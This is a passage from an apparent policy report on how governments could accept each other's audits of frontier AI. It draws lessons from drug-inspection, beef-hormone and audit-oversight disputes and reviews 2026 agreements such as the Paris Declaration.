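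This agreement provided access rather than mutual recognition, because the United States still did the inspecting. It shows that a rival may admit foreign inspectors to protect something it values, in this case the ability to raise money in New York. China could also limit what it exposed. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York exchange. They cited the cost of staying, but the timing suggests that China may have preferred to keep their files from inspectors.

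If a government offered market access in return for audits, an AI developer might make the same choice, submitting only its commercial models and keeping its most sensitive ones for domestic or military use.

### Beef and growth hormones

Many American farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The European Community banned this for its own farmers and, from January 1989, banned imports of beef from treated cattle. The United States and Canada argued that the meat was safe and that the ban protected European farmers from competition. In 1996 they took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

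The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health encourages governments to follow international standards. For food, these come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a United Nations body. In 1995 its members voted that farmers could safely use five of the six disputed hormones under stated conditions. The vote was 33 to 29, with seven abstentions, so the standard did not reflect a consensus on the risk.

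The WTO's Appellate Body decided the case in January 1998. It held that governments have a right to choose more protection than the international standard gives, but they must base the measure on a risk assessment, so the scientific evidence has to reasonably support it. The assessment doesn't need to give a numerical probability, and the government may follow a respected minority of scientists. The government may also consider how people use a product in practice, including whether farmers break the rules. But the assessment must address a specific risk, and it isn't enough to point out that science can never prove a substance completely safe.

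The Europeans lost on the evidence. Some of their studies dealt with hormones and cancer in general rather than with residues in meat from treated cattle. Other studies concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers used them properly. The Europeans argued that farmers might misuse them, but had not assessed how likely that was or what harm it would do.

The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef anyway. In 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to impose punitive tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year, and allowed Canada to do the same on a smaller scale. The EU commissioned more research and in 2003 adopted a new ban, permanent for one hormone and provisional for the other five. WTO rules allow provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient, as long as the government looks for better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. A second round of litigation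 ended in 2008 without a ruling on whether the new ban was legal.

The two sides settled in 2009 without agreeing about the hormones. The EU opened a quota for high-quality beef from untreated cattle, and the United States withdrew its tariffs in stages. The EU still rejects the American judgment that the hormones are safe, but it relies on certificates from American officials, who run a programme to verify that the cattle never received hormones. In 1999, after European laboratories found hormones in some of the certified beef, the United States had to tighten the programme.

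These WTO rules don't cover AI, but governments could borrow the test for their own agreements. Suppose Brava rejects Arden's audit of the fictional developer Quillon. Brava would fail the test if its only reason were that nobody can rule out a catastrophe. It would have a much stronger case if an experiment had shown Quillon's model manipulating lonely users, even if most researchers thought the effect was small. A government alarmed about dangers that no one has observed yet may find the test unfair. It could rely on the rule for provisional measures, but it would then have to keep looking for evidence.

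The settlement itself would be harder to copy for AI. A European who eats untreated beef is safe from the hormones whatever Americans eat. But if Corin allows a model that Arden has banned, a criminal in Corin can use it to attack Arden's hospitals.

### When should a public body do the audit?

The five arrangements differ in who does the checking. Government inspectors visit drug factories and inspect the auditors of Chinese companies, while private laboratories test IT products under government supervision. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain such differences by comparing nine auditing regimes. Eight are American, covering aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, securities, and cybersecurity in nuclear power plants, electricity grids and government contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

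For each regime, they rated the industry and the audit on seven factors. Four of these make an audit critical, in their terms: how uncertain the risk is, how badly it could hurt outsiders, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The other three are how many companies share the market, how rare the auditors' skills are, and how much the public cares. They used simple measures for each factor. For example, they estimated how rare the skills were from salaries, such as $122,000 for a nuclear cybersecurity analyst.

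Public bodies did more of the auditing where audits were critical and a few companies dominated the market, as in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation. Private auditors did more where there were many products or companies to check and the potential harm was lower, as with radio devices and company accounts. Stein and colleagues use this pattern to propose three steps for choosing an auditor. A government first asks whether the audit is critical enough to need an auditor the company hasn't chosen. It then asks who has the staff, skills and access to do the audit, or could acquire them efficiently. Finally, it picks the type of auditor that fits both answers.

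For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that need access to a model's inner workings or involve national security. Private auditors under public supervision could examine a company's management and security, and run standard question-and-answer tests. A single threat might need up to a dozen auditors, and a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff. Brundage and colleagues are more doubtful about public auditors because most governments struggle to recruit experts and keep up with the technology. They would have private auditors do most of the auditing while governments set the rules and enforce them. Both papers want private auditors to be publicly supervised. They disagree mainly about who should run the most sensitive tests.

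The study is better evidence of what governments do than of what works. It covered only nine regimes, didn't measure whether their audits were effective, and assumed that a regime works well if its auditors suit the industry. Aviation is one of its examples of high public involvement, yet the FAA's involvement did not stop the MAX from flying with a fatal flaw. The study also covered audits within a single jurisdiction, and its advice is harder to apply across borders because the tests it assigns to public bodies involve the information that governments are least willing to share. A foreign government would have to trust the result while seeing little of the evidence.

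It did find, though, that in several industries, including aviation and healthcare, public bodies began by examining companies closely and used what they learned to write more standard guidelines. Private auditors could then take over some of the work. Governments that want to rely on foreign AI audits may similarly have to do some audits themselves first.

### Shared risk tolerance or trust in competence?

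| Case | What one side accepts from the other | Did they accept the same risks? | Did they trust each other's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT security | Certificates, mostly up to EAL2 | They didn't have to | Up to a point |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Much of the FAA's certification work | Broadly | Less after the crashes |
| Drug factories | Inspection reports | Not always, when approving drugs | Yes, after years of assessment |
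| Chinese companies' auditors | The United States accepts nothing and inspects for itself | They feared different harms | No |
| Beef hormones | Certificates that cattle were untreated | No | Mostly, after the US programme improved |

Governments can rely on each other's inspectors even when they disagree about what is safe, as they did in the drug and beef cases. But sharing a risk tolerance doesn't guarantee mutual recognition. European and American aviation regulators wanted much the same level of safety, and EASA still cut back its reliance on the FAA when it lost confidence in the FAA's work.

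But trusting another government's competence justifies accepting only some of its work. The EU trusts American officials to report which cattle received hormones, but it would not let them decide whether the hormones are acceptable, however competent they were. A difference in risk tolerance therefore matters little when a government accepts another's evidence, and a great deal when it accepts another's verdict or permission to sell.

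"Competence" also has to include independence. The FAA's engineers knew a great deal about aircraft, but the larger problem was how much they left to Boeing. Chinese audit firms belonged to the same global networks as the leading American ones, yet the United States would not rely on Chinese supervision of them. A foreign government therefore has to ask both whether an auditor could find a problem and whether anyone could stop the auditor from reporting it.

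Political friendship might instead explain both the trust and the recognition. The most successful case, drug inspections, involves close allies, and the case with the least trust involves the United States and China. Friendship can't be the whole explanation, because the EU and the United States were also allies during the failed attempt of 1998 and throughout the beef dispute. Still, none of the five cases shows strategic rivals relying heavily on each other's inspectors.

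### What made recognition last

The mutual recognition arrangements that have lasted are narrow in scope. Drug regulators accept each other's factory inspections but decide separately whether to approve drugs, and IT certifiers limited recognition to the level at which their results were comparable. The 1998 drug agreement, which required regulators to judge each other's whole regulatory systems, failed.

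Members also watched each other work before relying on each other. The FDA observed audits in Europe for years, and CCRA experts shadow a new issuer's certifications. Observers can learn things that aren't in a rulebook, such as whether an inspector follows up a suspicious answer. Observation also has to continue after members start relying on each other. EASA's involvement had shrunk year by year because the arrangement seemed to be working, so it was less able to notice that the FAA was relying too much on Boeing.

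Each government kept the right to make its own decision in particular cases without ending the agreement. The FDA can inspect a European factory itself, a CCRA member can refuse a certificate for a classified system, and EASA could insist on its own review of the MAX. These exceptions leave companies with less certainty, but a government that can check a doubtful case has less reason to leave the whole agreement, and may join only because it has that option.

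Economic pressure may win access to evidence more easily than it changes a government's tolerance for risk. The threat of delisting helped persuade China to admit inspectors within two years of the US law. Punitive US tariffs on European goods lasted about a decade, but the EU still bans hormone-treated beef. The United States asked China to show its files and asked the EU to accept a risk that many European voters rejected. The comparison is rough because the sums at stake were also very different.

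### Why AI is harder

AI lacks the settled standards that made the stronger arrangements possible. Drug inspectors had common rules and decades of practice, and smart card laboratories had agreed lists of attacks. Where IT evaluators lacked that detail, their results were not comparable enough, even though they shared a standard and a scale of seven levels. Governments could publish a scale of AI assurance levels fairly quickly, but auditors would need much longer to learn to apply it the same way.

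The FDA took a little over five years to assess Europe's inspectorates. Governments may not have that long to assess AI auditors, because AI systems change within months. A developer that releases a major model every 110 days or so would release about 17 in that time. CCRA certificates stay on the main list for five years, which would be far too long for an AI audit. The speed of these changes is a reason to assess the auditors rather than each model, since an inspectorate's honesty and skill should change more slowly than the technology. Even then, auditors who were competent with last year's models may not know how to test newer ones.

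Countries also compete for strategic advantage in AI more than they do in medicines or beef. The closest of the five cases is the dispute over Chinese companies' auditors, in which the United States could threaten to withdraw something that China couldn't easily replace. Neither country has an obvious equivalent threat to make over AI, and each may value its lead in the technology more than access to the other's market.

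## Which parts of a foreign AI audit could governments accept today?

Drug regulators and IT certifiers rely on their foreign counterparts under agreements that governments wrote for that purpose, but governments have no such agreement for frontier AI. A government that wants to use a foreign AI audit has to fit it into laws written for other purposes or into one of the looser partnerships that governments formed in 2026. None of these laws or partnerships requires a government to accept a foreign audit of a frontier model, but several make it easier to accept the evidence behind one.

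| Route | What a government could accept through it | Main limit for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 39 | A foreign assessor's competence to apply EU rules | Covers high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A finding that a company manages AI in an orderly way | Nobody has to test the model, and the company sets its own risk limits |
| WTO rules on product standards | Foreign test results and certificates | Cover goods, and a government can refuse if it isn't satisfied |
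| Digital trade agreements | Very little | Mostly promises to cooperate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with equivalent federal rules | Foreign rules don't count |
| UK agreements with Canada and Australia | Information, research and testing methods | No duty to accept anything |
| Paris Declaration | Published findings in a shared format | Leaves out sensitive findings; the US and China haven't signed |

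### Article 39 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 39, an organisation based outside the EU may do the work of a "notified body", which assesses products against EU rules, if the EU has an agreement with the organisation's home country. The organisation must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance", according to *Article 39*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. With such an agreement, a Canadian body could assess a Canadian company's facial recognition system, and the company would not need a second assessment in Europe. The body would apply EU rules, so the EU would rely on its competence and not on Canada's view of the risks.

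Article 39 of the EU's AI Act doesn't appear to cover general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39* page, the Act defines conformity assessment as showing that a high-risk AI system meets the requirements for such systems. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 39* page, the article is in the chapter on high-risk systems, and the supervision of general-purpose models has its own section. The Commission does that supervision itself, so notified bodies do no work there that a foreign organisation could take over. If a company built its facial recognition system on a frontier model, a foreign body could assess the system but would have no reason to check whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

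EU lawmakers wanted to accept more foreign assessments. A recital in the AI Act encourages the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries (Springlex, 2024), though recitals only explain a law and create no duties of their own. But the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, so neither side is under much pressure to negotiate soon.

A less formal route already exists for frontier models. The EU's code of practice calls for qualified, independent evaluators but doesn't require them to be European. An American or British evaluator can therefore test an American model, and the developer can include the results in what it sends the Commission, which then draws its own conclusions.

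### Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certified company needs, among other things, an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, a procedure for assessing risks, and regular internal audits. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, the firm Desai runs, had certified it under the standard.

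Several layers of checking make these certificates usable abroad. The certifier audits the company, a national accreditor checks the certifier, and accreditors from other countries check the accreditor. Global Accreditation Cooperation organises the last step. It was formed in January 2026 by the merger of ILAC, which covered laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum, which covered certifiers. American and Chinese accreditors both take part, making this one of the few systems in which institutions from the two countries already rely on each other's checks. But the members are accreditors, and their promises to each other don't bind governments.

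A government also learns little from a certificate about what a model can do. Suppose the fictional developer Quillon's policy is to withhold a model only if it completes a dangerous task in at least 60% of test runs. A certifier could truthfully confirm that Quillon had adopted the policy, run the tests and acted on the results. A government that wanted safeguards at 20% would learn only that Quillon had followed its own policy. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks, so one could outlast several of Quillon's models.

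Accreditation might be more useful for laboratories that test models. Under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17025, an accreditor checks that a laboratory uses sound methods, keeps proper records and estimates the uncertainty of its results. A government could then accept the laboratory's score without accepting anyone's opinion about which score is safe. But the laboratories would first need stable methods, and the joint exercises showed that even government institutes can get different scores on simple tests.

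### Trade law

The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade comes closest to requiring governments to accept foreign audits. Its members must accept the results of each other's conformity assessments "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ from their own, but only if the importing government is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives as much assurance as its own. A government that doubts a foreign auditor can refuse, and doubts about AI audits are easy to justify at the moment. The agreement also covers only goods, so it could apply to a robot with a built-in model but probably not to an online chatbot.

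The WTO's separate agreement on services lets governments recognise foreign certificates for companies that supply services, but doesn't require them to. If Britain chose to accept Canadian audits of AI developers, it would have to give Japan a fair chance to show that Japanese audits deserved the same treatment. Britain could still refuse if Japan's audits were worse. A few friendly countries could therefore start accepting each other's audits without everyone else, as long as they were ready to explain why they left others out.

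Digital trade agreements mention AI more directly but require little. Under the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, members are to "endeavour to promote" frameworks for the safe and responsible use of AI, which they can do without consulting any foreign audits.

Some trade agreements could limit auditors' access to source code. Under the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020, a government may not demand a company's source code as a condition of letting it sell software. The agreement makes an exception for a regulator that needs the code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination. An audit of one developer would probably qualify, but a rule requiring every developer to open its code to auditors every year might not. It is also unclear whether a model's weights count as source code.

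### The American states

Illinois's audit law, SB 315, lets developers satisfy certain state duties by complying with the matching federal rules. A state agency must first designate any federal rules that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The comparison covers incident reporting, catastrophic risk reduction, and independent audits. California and New York have a similar arrangement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

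The Illinois clause covers only federal rules, so a developer can't satisfy it with a British or Japanese audit. The legislature could add foreign rules, but because American states have limited power to make agreements with other countries, it would probably have to do so without getting anything in return.

Comparing audit requirements could be hard even between a state and the federal government, although the problem usually arises between countries. The clause covers federal guidance documents as well as laws, so if a federal agency turned the White House accord into guidance, Illinois would have to decide whether an auditor who checks that a company's controls "are operating as intended" does the same job as an auditor under Illinois law.

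### What governments agreed in 2026

Australia and the UK signed a memorandum on AI safety and security in May. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists three aims: sharing information and good testing practice, doing joint research, and supporting the international network of AI institutes. The UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* describes much the same plans. Neither document mentions accepting the other country's audits. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, so it had few results to share.

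The UK and Canada used more promising language on 13 October. They plan to develop interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The two governments would be recognising practices, such as a way of protecting model weights from thieves, rather than each other's audits. They could agree that a practice is sound and still each insist on checking whether a particular company follows it. They promised only to explore "coordinated evaluation activities".

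The partnership may be more useful for its plan to share sensitive reports through Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States. Governments can't publish the most worrying findings of an AI audit, and these five already have secure ways to exchange secrets.

Australia and Canada published the full text of their own agreement in March, and it is a good example of how lightly officials commit themselves. The *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) creates no legally binding obligations. Each country pays its own costs, and neither can take a dispute to court. The memorandum doesn't authorise them to share classified information, and either can leave with six months' notice. Like the UK and Canada, they want interoperable standards for evaluating AI.

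### The Paris Declaration

The broadest of the new agreements is the declaration that governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Some press reports, including BetaKit's, list only six. The same six appear in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), an earlier version that lacks Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK and was still open to other signatories. Both versions list Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies, but only the earlier one lists the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

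Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The signatories' most relevant promise for auditing is to publish the "non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format", so that people can compare them. They also agreed to create a public repository, which could include risk assessments, testing tools and stress test results. They want common technical standards, with a focus on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

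The signatories let each country set its own pass mark. They promise to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. The word "recognized" allows a government to adopt a foreign standard but doesn't require it to. Developers agree to support independent evaluations only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company could probably use these qualifications to justify refusing an auditor.

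The wording also differs slightly between official copies. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas where the signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian copy doesn't.

According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange between countries on assessing risks, while noting that governments could oversee models in different ways. Governments could do both by sharing evidence and letting each country reach its own conclusions.

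### One test, two verdicts

In this invented example, an auditor in the country of Arden tests Quillon's newest model on a simulated break-in at a water company, and the model succeeds in 24 of 100 runs. Because chance affects the result, the auditor also reports a 95% interval of about 17% to 33%, roughly the range of true success rates that would fit the test. Arden requires extra safeguards once a model's success rate reaches 20%. Brava, which is less worried about hacking, requires them at 50%.

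Both governments can accept all of this evidence and still reach opposite verdicts. Brava's decision is easy, because even 33% is well below its threshold. Arden's is harder, because its 20% threshold lies inside the interval. Arden requires the safeguards if it goes by the measured rate of 24%, or if Quillon must show that the rate is below 20%, since the interval extends to 33%. But if Arden must show that the rate is above 20%, Quillon can sell the model unchanged, since the true rate could be as low as 17%.

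Arden could also pay for more runs. If the model kept succeeding 24% of the time, 400 runs would narrow the interval to about 20.1% to 28.4%, which is just enough for Arden to decide. Brava wouldn't want to share the cost, because no likely result would change its decision. Arden should choose its rule before it sees any scores, or Quillon will suspect that officials picked the rule to get the answer they wanted.

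The governments also need to say what their thresholds measure. If each attempt independently has a 24% chance of success, a hacker who tries three times has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Brava would have to require the safeguards if its 50% threshold applied to three attempts instead of one.

### What a shared file would save

A shared file would need enough detail for Arden and Brava to reach their own conclusions, but it wouldn't need a pass or fail verdict. It should identify the exact version of the model, preferably with a digital fingerprint, and give the date of the test. The auditor should record the instructions, tools and computing budget, whether the safeguards were on, how the scoring worked, and what happened in every run. The file should also name the auditor, disclose who paid, and list the dangers the audit didn't cover.

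The main saving is on testing. Accepting Arden's evidence halved the cost of Quillon's three audits in the earlier example, and the saving grows with the number of countries. If all nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration wanted the same $600,000 of tests, running them once and sharing the results would save $4.8 million per model.

With full records, a government can also correct a mistake without repeating the test. Suppose Arden's analysts read the records and find that in 20 of the 76 failed runs, the test software crashed before the model could start. Without those runs, the model succeeded in 24 of 80, or 30%, with an interval of about 21% to 41%. Arden can now require the safeguards under any of its possible rules. Brava's verdict stays the same. If Arden had received only a foreign certificate marked "passed", it would not have found the error.

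### What the countries would still argue about

Arden and Brava could still disagree about whether the test was realistic, and running the same test more times wouldn't settle that. Brava might object that a real water company has guards, alarms and engineers who would notice an attack, so the model would rarely succeed outside the laboratory. Arden might reply that a criminal could give the model better tools than the auditor did.

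Governments would also disagree about what to test for, since they worry about different harms. A large country that pays for most of the testing will tend to decide what goes into the file. Sierra Leone can now use findings from richer signatories, but it has little influence over which questions their auditors ask.

A full record of a successful break-in would show others how to carry one out, so the Paris repository could hold only a summary giving the 24 successes in 100 runs and the interval. Arden's analysts couldn't have found the crashed runs from that summary, so the file would also need a confidential part that governments exchange through secure channels. Canada and the UK have such channels, but some of the other signatories may not. If Quillon were an American company, the US government might also object to sharing the confidential part, since it has reportedly asked companies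 to delay British testing.

Finally, if Brava admits the model without extra safeguards, criminals in Brava could still use it against Arden. The shared file would let Arden anticipate the danger and warn its water companies, but Arden couldn't make Brava change its threshold.

### How a country could stop relying on the files

A government that uses another country's evidence would need a way to stop if it lost confidence in that evidence. Stopping is easier when governments share evidence than when they share verdicts. Brava never accepted Arden's decision about Quillon, so it doesn't have to withdraw anyone's permission to sell. It can refuse new files from the auditor it distrusts and run its own tests.

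An agreement could list in advance the acceptable reasons for a government to review decisions it based on a foreign audit. For example, the auditor might lose its accreditation or hide who paid for the work. The developer might change the model after the test or refuse to release the full records. An accident might also reveal a danger that the auditor tested for and missed. The government would then review its past decisions based on that auditor's files, starting with those where the score was close to the government's threshold.

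Governments might also misuse suspension to protect their own auditors or developers from competition. To prevent this, they could follow the beef hormones ruling and require a suspending government to point to evidence of a specific problem. A provisional suspension could begin immediately and end after, say, 60 days unless the government had found such evidence.

Australia and Canada can each stop using the other's results at any time, because their memorandum doesn't oblige them to use those results. The six months' notice it requires is only for leaving the memorandum altogether. If governments later make reliance binding, they should keep the freedom to stop at any time. Six months' notice would be much too slow, because Quillon would release one or two new models before it ended. Governments should also keep some testers of their own, as European aviation regulators did.

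### Is this too weak to matter?

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text, but that without regulators to follow it up, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before."

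Doubts about the repository are reasonable. The signatories set no deadline for it and no penalty for leaving it empty. The governments of the two countries with the most advanced AI industries have not joined. Companies could publish flattering results and withhold alarming ones as "sensitive". A shared file could even do harm if Quillon advertised its inclusion in the repository as a sign of approval and customers believed it.

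Evidence can't stop a dangerous model by itself, but some governments already have the power to stop or punish a developer and lack good information about when to use it. The European Commission, for example, can fine developers and could use another country's test records to decide which companies to investigate. Martin-Bariteau's objection is therefore strongest in countries such as Canada and the UK, where the government has little power to act on a bad result. Those countries would need their own laws even under a more ambitious international agreement.

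Shared evidence could also pressure governments that prefer to ignore a danger. Without it, Brava's ministers could claim they had no reason to think Quillon's model was good at hacking. Once the result is public, they have to explain why a success rate of 24% doesn't worry them. They may have a good explanation, but opposition politicians, journalists and insurers can question it.

Critics would prefer a shared limit on risk, but Arden and Brava would first have to settle the disagreement that led them to choose different thresholds. If they waited for that before exchanging test records, each would keep paying for its own tests and neither would learn how far it could trust the other's auditors. Drug regulators cooperated without first reaching that kind of agreement.

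This defence works only if governments use the files. The signatories could show that they do by publishing, within a year, one case in which a government demanded a repair, restricted a model or opened an investigation because of another country's tests. If none of the nine could name such a case, the critics would probably be right about the Declaration.

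## What international arrangements could work while governments still disagree?

Governments that only share test records remain free to ignore them. A stronger arrangement would commit them to specific actions, such as admitting a model that a foreign auditor has passed or blocking one from a country with lax rules. The four designs below do this in different ways and require different amounts of agreement about the risk.

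| Design | Who must agree | What inspectors check | Enforcement | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club of like-minded states | A few governments that want similar things from an audit | Developers | Members stop accepting a careless member's audits | Companies pick the weakest auditor |
| Certified countries | A core group, on minimum rules | Each country's laws and regulator | Certified countries restrict trade with the others | A producer that nobody can replace stays out |
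| UN-linked institution | Most UN members, including the powerful ones | Whatever the members negotiate | Publicity and reports to UN bodies | Vetoes, slow talks and weak powers |
| Conditional obligation | Governments with different forecasts | Whether AI has reached a threshold, then whether each party does its duty | Penalties that the parties set in advance | A party disputes the trigger or breaks its promise |

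### A club of like-minded governments

The simplest design is a group of governments that accept each other's audits in full, including the verdicts. Members have to want much the same thing from an audit, so the group avoids the disagreement by admitting only governments that agree about the risks. Arden, for example, would look for partners that also fear biological weapons and leave out Corin, which is sceptical.

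The members save the cost of repeated audits, but a company with something to hide will go to the member with the worst auditors. Suppose auditors in four of the club's five countries miss 20% of dangerous models and those in the fifth miss 50%. A company that chooses the fifth country has a 50% chance of getting a dangerous model into all five markets. The members could instead draw the auditor's country by lot, which would cut the chance to 26%.

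Members can punish a careless member by refusing to accept its audits, but they have to notice the carelessness first. To do that, they would need to repeat a sample of each other's audits every year, which would use up some of the savings from accepting each other's work.

The larger problem is that a club without the United States could examine American companies only as far as the companies and Washington allowed, as the dispute over British testing suggests. The United States does form groups of friendly countries on AI. According to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, it promotes one called Pax Silica, which aims to protect AI and chip supplies from China. But governments can agree on whom to buy chips from and still disagree about what an auditor should look for.

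### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. A core group of governments would agree on minimum rules for overseeing civilian AI. The new body would check whether each country's laws met the minimum and whether its regulator enforced them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop selling those countries the specialised chips that AI developers need.

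A country could lose its own certificate if it failed to write these bans into its laws. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual difficulty with international penalties, which is that governments have to act together to punish a rule-breaker and each is tempted to leave it to the others. Under their plan, governments would have to act together to let a rule-breaker go unpunished.

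The organisation's staff would mainly deal with governments, and each country's own regulator would examine the companies. A country with leading developers could therefore join without letting foreign inspectors see its companies' secrets. Countries without auditors could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. The plan leaves out AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services, so a government that mainly fears a rival's military AI would get little from it.

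The plan requires some agreement on minimum rules. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a "very partial" consensus among a few major players could be enough to begin. Any minimum that Arden, Brava and Corin agreed on would probably cover only dangers that all three accept, and each would add its own rules at home.

Aviation offers some evidence that a system of certifying countries can work. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards for how governments supervise their airlines. In May 2021 the US regulator, the FAA, found that Mexico did not meet these standards, lowered its rating, and barred Mexican airlines from adding new flights to the United States. Mexico reformed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023.

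The Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering, has a more mixed record. In 2022 it reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012, but that many did much worse at making those laws work. A government could likewise pass an AI audit law to get its certificate but hire very few people to enforce it.

An import ban would be hard to apply to AI. A customs officer can see an aircraft but can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified chatbot to design a pump. Online services don't pass through customs, so governments would have to block websites or fine the businesses that used them.

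The threat of exclusion is also much stronger against some countries than others. Suppose Corin's companies make $6 billion a year from selling AI products to certified countries, and certification would cost Corin $2 billion a year, so Corin should join. Now suppose a larger country produces models that nobody else can match, and businesses in the certified countries would lose $50 billion a year without them. Those businesses would demand an exception, and their governments would probably grant one. The United States, where most of the leading developers are, is in roughly that position today, and its officials reject global governance of AI. The plan could probably put pressure on most countries but not on the United States.

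### What 22 leaders asked for

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal at UN headquarters in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the Finnish president's website, was signed by the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

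The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get expertise and "trusted evaluation". They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

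The appeal's wording commits nobody to much. The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing, though only governments can make a test mandatory. UN members could explore an institution for years without creating one. As the Hindustan Times notes, the appeal isn't binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Not signing doesn't always mean opposition. Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, and Stanciuc reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency. But without the United States and China, the signatories govern few of the companies they want to test.

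UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the appeal. He also welcomed a paper on loss of human control that the UN's scientific panel released the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). A few days earlier he had said that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", as Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* reports.

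Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA's inspectors check that countries haven't diverted nuclear material to weapons. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts also want an AI deal like nuclear arms control, with verification and restraint on both sides.

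An international AI institution could start weak and gain powers after a failure, as the IAEA did. The IAEA began work in 1957 with limited powers. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the agency was checking the sites Iraq had declared. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger model for inspections, which many countries have since accepted. But the stronger model came 40 years after the agency began work, and its inspectors look for uranium and plutonium, which are much harder to copy or hide than a file of model weights.

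The IAEA also depends on other bodies to punish violations. Trager and colleagues point out that it refers violations to the UN Security Council, which may not act. If an AI institution did the same, the United States and China could each veto action against their own developers. A UN institution would probably be more useful at first for work that doesn't depend on penalties, such as collecting incident reports and training testers.

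### China's organisation and the UN's dialogue

Two months before the leaders' appeal, China founded its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders and reports 10 African and 12 Asian signatories. According to *Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times, none of the 29 was a member of the G7 or the EU.

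By November, founding members had risen to 38 and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The Russian business site Klerk.ru lists the agreement as taking effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree and may have confused the two.

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to the RCC, an organisation of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, help AI systems work together, and support open-source AI. It will also help members exchange technology and run joint research and training, but none of these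 functions involves auditing developers.
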